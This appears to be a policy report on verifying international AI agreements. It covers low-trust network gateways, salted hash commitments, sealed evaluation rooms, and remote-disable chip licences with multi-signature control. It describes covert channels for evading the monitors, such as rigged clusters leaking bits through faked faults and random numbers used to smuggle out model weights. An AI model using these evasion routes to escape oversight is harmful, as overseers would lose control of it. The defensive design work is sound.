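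In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used its AI model Claude to find how the seeds for the ECDSA curves were generated (*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Someone had fed the current time into drand48, a standard random number generator, and taken its output 20 bytes at a time until a seed gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from the generator started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

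In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. He then worked out how many options the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶ possible starting times. Allowing the NSA to pick any of the first 16 (2⁴) valid curves for each starting time gives about 2³⁰ options. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit a hypothetical weakness, but it would have needed about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. Valsorda considers that attack completely ruled out. The procedure also produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, which remains unexplained but may be due to a software bug.

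The NSA could have avoided 26 years of suspicion by publishing a few lines of code in 2000. Parties to an AI agreement can do better by generating such numbers together. Each picks a random number and gives the other a commitment to it. After exchanging commitments, they reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose honestly. A party that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number and ask for another round, so the rules should treat a refusal as a breach. The parties can use the same exchange to choose which 300 chips go to the laboratory.

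## Collecting evidence without a chip that both sides must trust

No laboratory can yet prove that an advanced chip has no undocumented functions. Some researchers have therefore proposed designs in which each of two rival parties relies only on devices it made itself. The parties check each other's devices through optical parts simple enough for anyone to inspect under a microscope.

Research has only recently turned to collecting evidence without a chip that both sides must trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years of serious effort, but one of its schemes needed a "mutually verified" data centre to run private computations. In 2026 Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that collects evidence without any processor that both parties trust. Cankaya then added a way to check the evidence later.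 *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the whole system. It is a working paper published in June by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The system should work with AI chips that are already running. Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%.

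### Copying a signal with glass

Two parties that distrust each other first need a way to see the same message. An ordinary network switch can copy a message, but it contains a processor and firmware that someone could have rigged. A fibre splitter copies it using glass instead. Its maker fuses the cores of two optical fibres so that light entering one divides between both. An optical isolator, another simple part, lets light through in only one direction and can turn a cable into a one-way link. Either party can take one of these parts at random and send it to a laboratory for testing.

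### One answer's path through the gateway

When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the data centre's chips generate an answer. The answer travels in packets, small blocks of data whose headers hold addresses and other delivery details. On the way out, the packets pass through the Secure Gateway Device, just before the owner's equipment encrypts them for the internet.

1. Cleaning. Network standards leave some header fields for the sender to fill in. The gateway overwrites them with random values that the two parties have produced together. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection.
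2. Scheduling. The gateway holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. Hashing. A processor that the monitoring party relies on hashes the contents of each batch of packets, while the answer itself goes on to the customer.
4. First copy. The hash leaves on a separate fibre, where a splitter gives the monitored party a copy. The monitored party computes the same hash from its own records and compares the two.
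5. Re-timing. The hash passes through a device that the monitored party controls, which sends it on as a fresh signal.
6. Second copy. Another splitter returns part of the fresh signal to the monitoring party's processor, which confirms that the monitored party has not changed the hash.
7. Storage. Both parties record the hash and the time it reached them, and the monitored party keeps the answer.

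The monitoring party gets a 32-byte hash for each batch. The batch size is a compromise, because a separate hash for each packet would take a lot of storage, while a single hash for a whole month would force the parties to repeat a month's work to check it.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, used only to answer customers, would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year if the data were formatted very wastefully. That would take 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Better formatting and compression could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

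For the owner, the riskiest step is letting a rival's processor read the answers. The owner can reduce this risk by also encrypting traffic inside the building. The gateway then hashes the encrypted traffic, and the owner keeps the keys so that a later check can decrypt it. The parties would still have to agree on how to choose the keys.

### Random values and fresh light

Fixed header values would be simpler than random ones, but they would be predictable, and hackers can hijack a connection if they can guess its starting number. If one party chose the random values alone, it could use them to send its own messages.

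Each party therefore brings its own random number generator, and the two devices combine their numbers in a joint coin flip, the same exchange of commitments that can produce trustworthy numbers for a standard. If the monitored party's number is 1011 and the monitoring party's is 0110, they compare the numbers bit by bit and write 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. Both parties must commit to their numbers before revealing them, because otherwise the party that revealed second could choose the result. It could get 0000, for example, by repeating the first party's number.

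The gateway can't wait for this exchange for every packet, so the devices prepare the values in bulk and the gateway uses them in order. Both parties know which value comes next and can use their own splitters to check whether the gateway used it.

The monitored party re-times the hashes because it can check their values but not everything about the signal that carries them. The monitoring party's processor could leak something it had read by varying when it sends each hash or the wavelength of the light. The re-timer converts the incoming light into an electrical signal and uses it to drive a new laser on a schedule the monitored party sets, so that only the ones and zeros are passed on.

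The monitoring party will also want its processor to sign the hashes. The owner should insist on a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, since a processor able to choose among several could hide information in its choice.

### What a hash can give away

A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess that input. If a device sends the hash of either "yes" or "no", the receiver can hash both words and see which one matches.

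The same problem could affect the gateway. A chatbot produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Many services send each token to the customer separately, so a hash of one packet might cover only a single token and a little predictable formatting. The monitoring party could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance, then read the answers by looking up each packet's hash.

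Longer batches make guessing harder. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a machine as fast as the best Bitcoin-mining hardware, which could try about 5 × 10²⁰ inputs in a month. That would be enough to guess a little under four tokens if any token could follow any other, or nearly seven if the text is predictable enough that only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, as real text may be. Even in the second case, ten tokens would allow 10³⁰ combinations, which the same machine would take about 160 million years to try. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

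This protection depends on how predictable the text is. A standard refusal or a form letter could be easy to guess at any length, unless the batch also contained something unpredictable, such as precise times. A salt solves the problem more thoroughly. It is a long random number that the owner keeps secret and mixes with the data before hashing:

C = H(s ‖ x)

Here x is the data, s is the salt and C is the commitment. An attacker who guesses x correctly still cannot confirm it without s, and a 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. To open the commitment later, the owner reveals x and s, and the monitoring party checks that they hash to C. In the gateway, the owner would have to give the salt to the monitoring party's processor, which could use it but not send it back to that party. The joint coin flip may need salts too, since a short number is easy to guess from an unsalted commitment.

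A salt also lets a state declare everything at once and reveal it gradually. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies this to North Korea, which might refuse to give the United States a full list of its nuclear sites because the list could guide an attack. The paper divides the country into 151,200 points about a mile apart and makes a commitment for each, whether or not it contains a site. A tree of hashes combines the commitments into one value, short enough for a diplomat to bring to the talks on a piece of paper. North Korea could later reveal a single point by showing its data and 18 hashes from the tree, without revealing any other point.

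Philippe and colleagues have the host add a random number, called a salt, to each entry. Without salts, every empty stretch of countryside would produce a hash that the Americans could calculate for themselves, so the 18 hashes might show which regions had no sites. The inspectors contribute another random number, which proves that the host made the commitment after receiving it.

A state that fears disclosing a registry of its data centres could use the same method. It would commit to the full list when a treaty began and open entries as inspections went ahead. If the monitoring party suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates and ask for proof that the list included them.

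### One hash function from each government

Governments may distrust hash functions as well as chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) deals with this problem in a system for tracking American and Russian warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", and every move or repair adds an entry with the time, place, status and staff involved. The country that owns the warhead sends the other a commitment to the entry and a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules. At agreed intervals, the other country can choose entries and ask to see particular fields.

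Each field has its own salt, so the owner can reveal a warhead's location without revealing who moved it. The owner can recalculate each salt from a single secret key and the entry's position, so it doesn't need to store millions of them. The gateway could generate its salts the same way.

The United States uses SHA-256, an American standard, while Russia has its own family of hash functions called GOST R 34.11. The design applies both to the same data and joins the results:

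H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x)

To swap one entry for another later, a cheat would need two entries that have the same hash under both functions. Russia can therefore rely on the Russian function even if it suspects that the Americans have broken SHA-256, and the Americans can rely on SHA-256 even if they suspect that Russia has broken the Russian function.

Joining the results protects the country receiving a commitment better than the country making it. One sound function is enough to stop the sender from changing its declaration, but the sender needs both to keep its secret, because both work on the same salted data and a leak from either would expose it. Perry and Zhukov state their guarantee only for the receiver's side. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate combinations that keep every property as long as one of the functions has it, and a suspicious sender should ask for one of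 those.

Using both countries' hash standards as a political compromise makes zero-knowledge proofs require much more computation. Proving one step with SHA-256 alone takes about 826,000 constraints, compared with about 4,000 for a hash function designed for such proofs, and the Russian function adds more. In tests, preparing and generating the proof for one entry took about 37 minutes on a rented server, though the receiver could check it in about 23 milliseconds. Proving 10,000 entries a day would require about 260 such servers running around the clock. Two governments could afford that, and it would probably be easier than persuading either to accept the other's standard.

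For an agreement between the United States and China, the natural pair would be SHA-256 and China's SM3. The extra cost at the gateway would be small, because the gateway only computes hashes and doesn't have to prove anything about them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 13% of a configurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second. That is more than enough for the answers from 100,000 GPUs, even with the wasteful formatting.

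### Checking an answer in a sealed room

The hashes only become useful as evidence when someone compares them with the original data. In Cankaya's system, the comparison happens in a sealed evaluation room inside the monitored party's data centre, so confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

The room contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The monitored party trusts one, the monitoring party trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The chatbot's answer might come up for checking months after the customer read it:

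1. The monitoring party picks the hash of a batch at random and sends it in over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser.
2. The monitored party supplies the matching data, the AI model, and its own account of what the data is and how the chips produced it. Splitters give all three clusters the same input.
3. Each cluster hashes the data to confirm that it matches the commitment.
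4. Each cluster runs the model again on the customer's question and checks that it produces the same answer.
5. Each cluster applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The clusters compare results, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If all is well, the message contains only the hashes that the monitoring party asked about. Otherwise it points to the hashes of the suspicious data.

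The message leaves through a splitter and a re-timer, as the hashes did. If the monitored party can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer or the clusters disagree, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate and need rules for telling the two apart.

Rerunning a model requires powerful chips, which nobody can fully inspect. In Cankaya's design, each party splits the job between a small, simple computer that it trusts and a fast one that it doesn't. The trusted computer gives the fast one the question but not the answer that the monitored party reported, so a rigged fast computer can't copy that answer and has to do the computation.

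The repeated answer must match exactly, which is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the owner record everything that affects the order: the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which has published software that gives repeatable results in a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

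A program can easily apply rules about a model's identity, but rules about its use, such as a ban on helping to run covert influence campaigns, require judgement. Cankaya suggests AI "inspector agents" that read the data and return one of a few fixed answers. It is not yet known whether these agents can withstand deliberate deception.

The monitoring party can also run new screening software on old records, which helps it catch tricks that nobody knew about when the records were made. The owner could see this as a way to expand the inspection after signing the agreement. The owner should insist that the clusters run only programs both parties have signed, and that it may delete old data after a fixed period.

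The room needs stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the building because the monitoring party's computers inside it handle complete AI models. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged cluster could leak information by deliberately reporting false disagreements. If the room reported 3,200 results one by one and a single fault a day attracted no attention, the choice of which result to falsify could carry nearly 12 bits a day. Reporting only one verdict a day for the whole sample would reduce that to one bit. The parties should also set a limit on unexplained faults.

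### What a few thousand checks can show

Checking every record would take a second data centre, so the monitoring party checks a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges. If 0.1% of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

The same formula gives the number of chips a laboratory must dismantle, but checking a record destroys nothing, and the monitoring party can do it every day. The table assumes 3,200 checks a day and a steady rate of cheating.

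| False records | Chance of detection in one day | In 10 days | In 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 27% | 96% | Almost certain |
| 0.001% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

On a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, 0.01% of the work equals the output of 20 chips. A government that cheats while remaining in the treaty has to stay hidden every day, and one failure exposes it. Cankaya borrows this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied cheaters that care about being caught. Such a cheater gives up when the chance of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds the expected gain.

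The figures depend on the sample being unpredictable and the evaluation room detecting every false record. They also apply only to traffic that crosses the gateway, which gives no direct evidence of work whose results stay inside the building. To check for such work, Cankaya suggests testing the chips' memory. The monitoring party fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces and times the replies. If the machine had kept something else, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Its own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while another server takes one or two microseconds even over a fast link. Filling the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

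Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. The monitored party would prove that a committed model produced a given answer without exposing the data to a foreign computer. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, the monitoring party could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the work was false, even on a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. Proofs for a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs.

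Most current systems for producing these proofs reveal the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret, and use whole-number arithmetic that does not naturally reproduce the rounding on AI chips. So the sealed room is more practical for now.

### What both sides still have to trust

Cankaya and colleagues claim that their gateway needs no processor that both parties trust. The claim holds for processors, because the other side checks each one.

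| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing processor | Monitoring party | Recomputes every hash from the splitter's copy |
| Re-timer | Monitored party | Compares the signal that went in with the one that came out |
| Random number generators | Each party relies on its own | Requires a commitment before either number is revealed |
| Evaluation clusters | Each party relies on its own | Blocks any result on which the clusters disagree |
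| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect samples in a laboratory |
| Guards, sensors and cabling | Both | Both take part in the monitoring |

The last two rows show what both parties must still trust. Both sides can reasonably be asked to accept the optical parts, but the guarded building is a much larger demand. If one cable bypasses the gateway, the hashes cover only part of the data centre's traffic. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Sensors would listen for suspicious radio signals and sound, and could send the monitoring party nothing except an alarm.

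This kind of guarding has a precedent. *If you can't trust then verify*, an August 2026 essay that Cankaya reviewed, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors were looking for objects several metres long, whereas inspectors at a data centre would have to look for a hidden cable or transmitter, and some of them would work inside.

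The monitored party also has reason to fear the guards, who could carry secrets out themselves. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The monitored party could also adopt a rule from nuclear inspections that inspectors never take home equipment that has handled secrets. It would then keep or destroy the monitoring party's processors when they are retired.

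Even with a guarded building, a dishonest owner could get a limited amount of information past the gateway unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the main unsolved technical problem.

Nobody has built the gateway, and Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Its parts are more advanced. The German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and university researchers have built a header-cleaning device that works at 100 gigabits a second. That device was a reprogrammed commercial switch. One with the cleaning rules fixed in its circuits would be harder to tamper with, but nobody has built one yet.

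The design is best suited to data centres that answer customers' queries, where the outgoing traffic is mostly text. Training is harder to check because the chips exchange enormous amounts of numerical data that never leaves the building. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November review, notes that taps that keep up with full network speed are still an open problem in a recent plan for verifying large training runs. According to the review, no known published design commits to the numbers passing between chips as they travel.

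Cankaya also leaves open how to install the equipment securely, how to power it, and which device should feed data into the evaluation room before the signal splits. Whoever controls that device decides what all three clusters receive. The hash check would expose altered records, but other inputs, such as new screening software, would be unprotected unless the clusters also checked the signatures on them.

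Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first trial with one server that runs an AI model, one gateway and one server for the later checks. Two teams could each supply their own devices and try to cheat, which the British and Norwegian teams did not do in their nuclear exercises. If neither succeeded, larger tests could address the harder problem of guarding a whole building.

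## Remote disable and how to keep one party from using it alone

If a gateway or an attestation report goes wrong, the monitored party faces a false accusation that it can dispute. Remote disable acts on the chips themselves, so if it goes wrong, a data centre stops and the owner has to argue its case while the machines stand idle. At $30,000 a chip, a site with 100,000 chips has $3 billion of equipment that one lost key or faulty update could stop.

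The power to disable chips gives leverage even when nobody uses it, because a government that depends on those chips will think about it in every trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues judge that flexHEG devices that only verify would give states no new coercive power. If the devices also enforce rules, whoever sets the rules gains great power over the chips with very little effort.

### Four ways to stop a chip

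A direct shutdown command is a signed message that tells the chip to stop. It could arrive over the network, perhaps inside an ordinary firmware update, and take effect within seconds. The owner would get no warning, would see only that its chips had failed, and might need days to rule out a fault. A smuggler would keep the chips offline, so direct commands threaten honest, connected customers far more.

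With an expiring licence, the owner can know in advance when its chips will stop if renewal is refused. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that makers might be able to add licences to current chips through firmware, each good for a set number of operations or a set time. If a licence lasts 30 days and the owner requests a new one every week, the chips can still run for about three weeks after the first refusal. A licence counted in operations runs out sooner on a busy cluster, so the owner has to work out the date from its workload.

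Some features act as licences even though they aren't called that. If a chip stops working unless it regularly installs new firmware, its owner depends on whoever signs the firmware. If a chip stops when it can't reach a landmark server, the server's operator can shut it down by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the pings anonymous and letting chips accept several states' landmarks, but an operator could still ignore any chip that did not identify itself.

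A speed limit slows the hardware without stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip with a lapsed licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks features in processors that customers have bought. The owner would notice a drop to 1%, but could mistake a 10% drop for a software fault. To detect the smaller drop, the owner would have to run the same test job regularly and compare the times.

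In October 2026, a limit of this kind took effect on Ukraine's military drones without warning. The drones use Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, and their terminals stopped working above about 160 km/h. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, who said the change had disrupted a number of missions. Two days later, Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cited unnamed sources for the claim in its title. The limits were back in November, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

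SpaceX runs the satellites, so it can change the service at any time. An AI chip in its owner's building currently keeps working without anyone else's permission. A licence requirement would make the chip more like a subscription, because the owner would need continued permission to use it.

The embedded off-switch is the form of remote disable that would be hardest for an owner to remove. It uses thousands of small security blocks, whose allowances only signed licences can top up. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right. A block with no allowance left stops its part of the chip, which spoils the whole computation. To defeat the switch, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

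The owner would see random numbers going out and licences coming in. If new licences stopped coming, its warning would be the time left on the current one, which Petrie suggests should be a matter of days. After a power cut it would have no warning, because every allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. A data centre that lost electricity for a minute could not restart until new licences arrived.

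Having thousands of blocks makes the switch harder to defeat but gives the chip more ways to fail. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a year, and can't work around a broken one. About 1% of chips would fail every year because of the switch. That is about twice the 0.45% total failure rate at the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Petrie expects chip makers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

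The random numbers could also be used to leak data. Petrie estimates their size at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that this may worry the owners of data centres with no outside connection. If each of 100,000 chips sent that much every day, a rigged number generator could use the combined gigabyte a day to smuggle out a terabyte-sized AI model in under three years.

None of this exists yet. Ansari says hardware off-switches need research and development, and doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once designers add protection against electrical attacks.

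### The case for including a switch

An exporter might learn that chips licensed for export to Malaysia are in Shenzhen but have no way to seize them. A smuggler can also prevent location reports by disconnecting the chips, but a chip's operating licence expires whether or not the chip is online. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the authority stop approving a diverted batch, and predicts that this would discourage diversion.

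The main argument for remote disable under a treaty is speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large AI projects after the hardware was in use. A regulator or treaty body would set a quota of computation for each licence, and owners would request renewals online or through staff. Petrie and colleagues add that automatic enforcement can restrain actors that punishment does not deter, such as terrorists or states strong enough to resist sanctions. It would also stop a powerful state from dropping its promises overnight, which would make those promises more valuable to smaller states.

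These benefits would take years to arrive, because older chips would have no switch. A state with its own advanced factories could also leave the agreement gradually by making chips without the switch.

### The case for keeping verification and enforcement apart

Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, because one party could use them against another. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement if states build such tools anyway.

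False alarms are a practical reason for this caution. Suppose a treaty covers 200 data centres, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of failing a check by mistake. The system would wrongly flag a site about once every five months. An enquiry would take a few days of staff time, but an automatic shutdown would deprive an innocent country of a data centre. Faced with that risk, the monitored parties would fight over every threshold and sensor, and some would keep their chips out of the system.

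Baker and colleagues list many ways to respond to a violation that don't require a remote off switch, including sanctions, export controls and withdrawing from the same commitments. When the evidence is ambiguous, the monitoring party could first ask for clarification, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. The IAEA works with the consent of its member states and, as Ansari notes, can't remotely disable a nuclear plant.

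Petrie and colleagues' own analysis suggests that an agreement could last without automatic enforcement. In their simple game-theoretic model, an agreement is stable if the parties detect cheating before the cheater has more than a 75% chance of winning the race, see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination, and consider victory no more than about one and a half times as good as the existing balance of power. The model is too simple for the exact numbers to mean much, but the result applies both to agreements that only verify compliance and to those that enforce it.

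Licensing can help reveal a hidden data centre even when the monitoring party has no power to refuse licences. Baker and colleagues sketch a design in which a few of the monitored party's own chips would issue all the licences, and the monitoring party would watch every message to and from them. A hidden data centre would need licences too, so the monitoring party would see its requests. The monitored party would have to protect the issuing chips from sabotage and keep spares in secure places, because losing them would stop all the other chips.

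This is a better starting point than a shared off-switch because it deals with hidden data centres and leaves the monitored party in control. It would not stop a government from openly breaking the agreement, but the other parties would know at once and could respond by other means.

### What several keys change

If states do want a switch, the obvious protection is to divide control of it. Suppose that the monitored party, the monitoring party and a neutral body each hold a key, and that each is unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. If a licence needs all three signatures, the chance that at least one is missing is

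1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

If any two are enough, the system fails only when two or three signers are missing at once:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

Over a year, that is the difference between eleven days without a signature and less than three hours. The same calculation works in reverse for theft. The last column of the table assumes that each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen.

| Signatures needed to run | Time when no licence is available | Who can stop the chips by refusing | Chance that thieves can sign licences |
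|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.97% | Any one signer | 0.0001% |
| Any two | 0.03% | Any two signers | 0.03% |
| Any one | 0.0001% | Only all three together | 2.97% |

A thief who steals a licence key can run chips that should be locked but can't shut down anyone else's, as a thief with a key for shutdown commands could. Lost keys are a greater risk to owners of licensed chips than stolen ones. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

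The outage figures hold only if the signers fail independently. If a war or a flaw in shared software has a 0.1% chance of disabling all three, that risk alone is more than three times the 0.03% figure. Licences that last a month make most short outages harmless, but they do much less against a signer that refuses on purpose, which is what a monitored party has to worry about most.

Under the all-three rule, the monitored party's key doesn't protect it, because that key can't replace another party's missing signature. Under the two-of-three rule, the monitoring party can stop the chips only if the neutral body agrees. Under the any-one rule, the monitored party can license its own chips indefinitely, so it can block any shutdown.

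Some invented numbers illustrate the drawbacks of each rule. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitoring party will at some point refuse a licence for purely political reasons. The neutral body would support such a refusal one time in ten, and a justified refusal nine times in ten.

- All three must sign: a 10% risk of abuse, and justified shutdowns always work.
- Any two can sign: a 1% risk of abuse, and justified shutdowns work 90% of the time.
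- Any one can sign: no risk of abuse, and no shutdown works against the monitored party.

Even with the veto, the switch still has one use: stopping thieves from running stolen chips. The thieves would not have the state's key, so all three signers could refuse them. An exporter that worries only about smugglers would lose little protection by giving an honest government a veto, but the switch would not protect it if officials were helping the smugglers.

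One compromise is to let the monitored party delay a shutdown but not block it indefinitely. Its key alone could keep its chips running for, say, 60 days a year, after which it would need a second signature. That would give it two months to settle the dispute and move essential services elsewhere. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no agreed way to handle a signer that doesn't respond.

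### Limits on how anyone can use the switch

Long licences are the easiest safeguard to adopt. A smuggler who steals a chip with a fresh 90-day licence gets at most 90 days of use, or about 5% of a five-year life. In Petrie's design the smuggler would get none, because unplugging the chip to move it resets the allowance to zero. The monitoring party therefore gains little by insisting on daily licences.

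The reset would also affect honest owners after every power cut, so they need a way to restart without waiting. If the network is down, Petrie proposes using satellite links or carrying the requests and licences on storage devices. A better option is one of his alternative blocks, which combines a fixed identity number with a counter instead of generating a random number. The owner can predict each number, so a rigged block can't hide data in it, and the signers can approve the next few restarts in advance. The owner could keep these licences in a safe away from the chips, making it harder for thieves to take both. But the counter works by blowing tiny fuses, and an attacker might stop it by cutting off the high voltage this requires.

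The parties should also agree on a list of events that justify refusing to renew a licence, such as a theft the owner has reported or a diversion inspectors have confirmed. A chip can't determine whether such an event has happened. The signers' software could renew every licence automatically unless a refusal named an event on the list and included evidence for it.

The abuse to watch for is withholding a signature, which a log of issued signatures would not show. The public log should therefore record each request when the owner makes it, with a deadline for the answer, so that everyone can see when a request goes unanswered. Owners could combine the requests from many chips into one commitment to avoid revealing how many chips they have.

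A fallback limits the damage if every other safeguard fails. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline, like a bill of rights, under which a chip without a licence could still run in small clusters or run programs the parties had approved in advance, such as a hospital's diagnostic model. The fallback must be simple, because flaws in it would be hard to repair. The 1% speed in the RAND proposal is even simpler, and would leave 100,000 chips with the computing power of 1,000. That might keep a few essential services running without being much use for training a large model.

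The parties also need a way to end the arrangement. Petrie's design builds the public keys permanently into the chip, so a chip would still need its old signers after a treaty collapsed. A single licence with no time limit wouldn't help, since its allowance disappears at the next restart. If the signers published their private keys, anyone could license any chip, which would in effect remove the switch. The parties could agree in advance to do this when the treaty ends, and give copies of the keys to third countries in case a signer refuses.

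### Allies and the F-35

America's allies raised the same objection in 2025 about the F-35, a fighter jet that the United States builds with partner countries. After Washington abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine in early March, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could also remotely disable European F-35s. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies were publicly reconsidering which fighters to buy, and Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) covered the doubts in Canada and Europe.

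Officials first answered with denials. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence department said it could use its weapons without anyone's consent. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* records that on 18 March the Pentagon office running the programme stated, "There is no kill switch."

No public evidence contradicts the denials that the F-35 has a kill switch, but TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* explains that the United States could ground foreign jets without one by ending its support. Owners have to send many sealed electronic parts to approved facilities for repair. The jets also depend on an American-controlled network for spare parts and for mission data, including details of enemy air defences. Without that support a fleet would soon decline, although it would not stop in a day.

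Buyers had already tried to get more than assurances. Britain wanted its own laboratory for programming mission data, but the United States gave its final refusal in 2009, reasoning that partners would trust it to act in good faith. Israel is the only operator that negotiated the right to fly outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Turkey's dependence became clear in 2019, when the United States, with other partners' support, expelled it from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld jets Turkey had already paid for.

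Some experts pointed to mutual dependence as reassurance. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, noted that the British arms company BAE Systems earned 42% of its 2023 revenue in the United States and 26% in Britain. That gives the American and British governments reasons to keep cooperating, but a smaller buyer without such an industry has less bargaining power.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested a different remedy. He said a country could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone if American updates stopped, according to TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be 'Jailbroken'* (2026) notes that outsiders can't verify the claim and that the Netherlands now has no other fighter.

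Israel's arrangement is the most useful precedent for AI chips because it gave the buyer the means to keep operating without the seller. Denials gave buyers nothing they could test. Tuinman's remark is a warning to anyone designing an off-switch, because if even a close ally talks about breaking into its own aircraft, buyers of licensed chips would have good reason to start trying to defeat the licence as soon as the chips arrived.

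### When a state could rationally accept

A buyer that can't get the chips without a switch can treat the decision as a bet. Let V be what the chips are worth to it, A the worth of the best alternative without a switch, p the chance of an unjustified shutdown, and L the extra damage from a sudden stop. Accepting makes sense if

(1 − p)V − pL > A

Suppose the alternative chips are 60% as useful as the ones with a disable switch, and a sudden stop would do damage worth three times the value of the chips. The buyer should accept the switch only if the chance of a sudden stop is below 10%. If the chips run air defences or hospitals and the damage would be 20 times their value, that limit falls to about 2%. If long licences and a fallback cut the damage to half the chips' value, the limit rises to 27%. A commercial cloud company might therefore reasonably accept a switch with several months' warning,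 but a defence ministry should refuse one in almost any form.

Two rival powers face a different problem, because each could disable the other's chips. If either can act alone, the arrangement is dangerous in a crisis, since the side that shuts down its rival first gains the advantage. One solution is a joint licence, a single list of both countries' chips that the two governments would sign each day. No chip would run without both signatures. By refusing to sign, either government could stop both countries' chips, but not the other's alone.

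The joint licence would still not bind the two countries equally. The one that relied more on AI would lose more from a stoppage, while the one with better chip factories could more easily replace the licensed chips. Both would want to exempt their armed forces, and each would suspect the other of using the exemption to hide a forbidden project.

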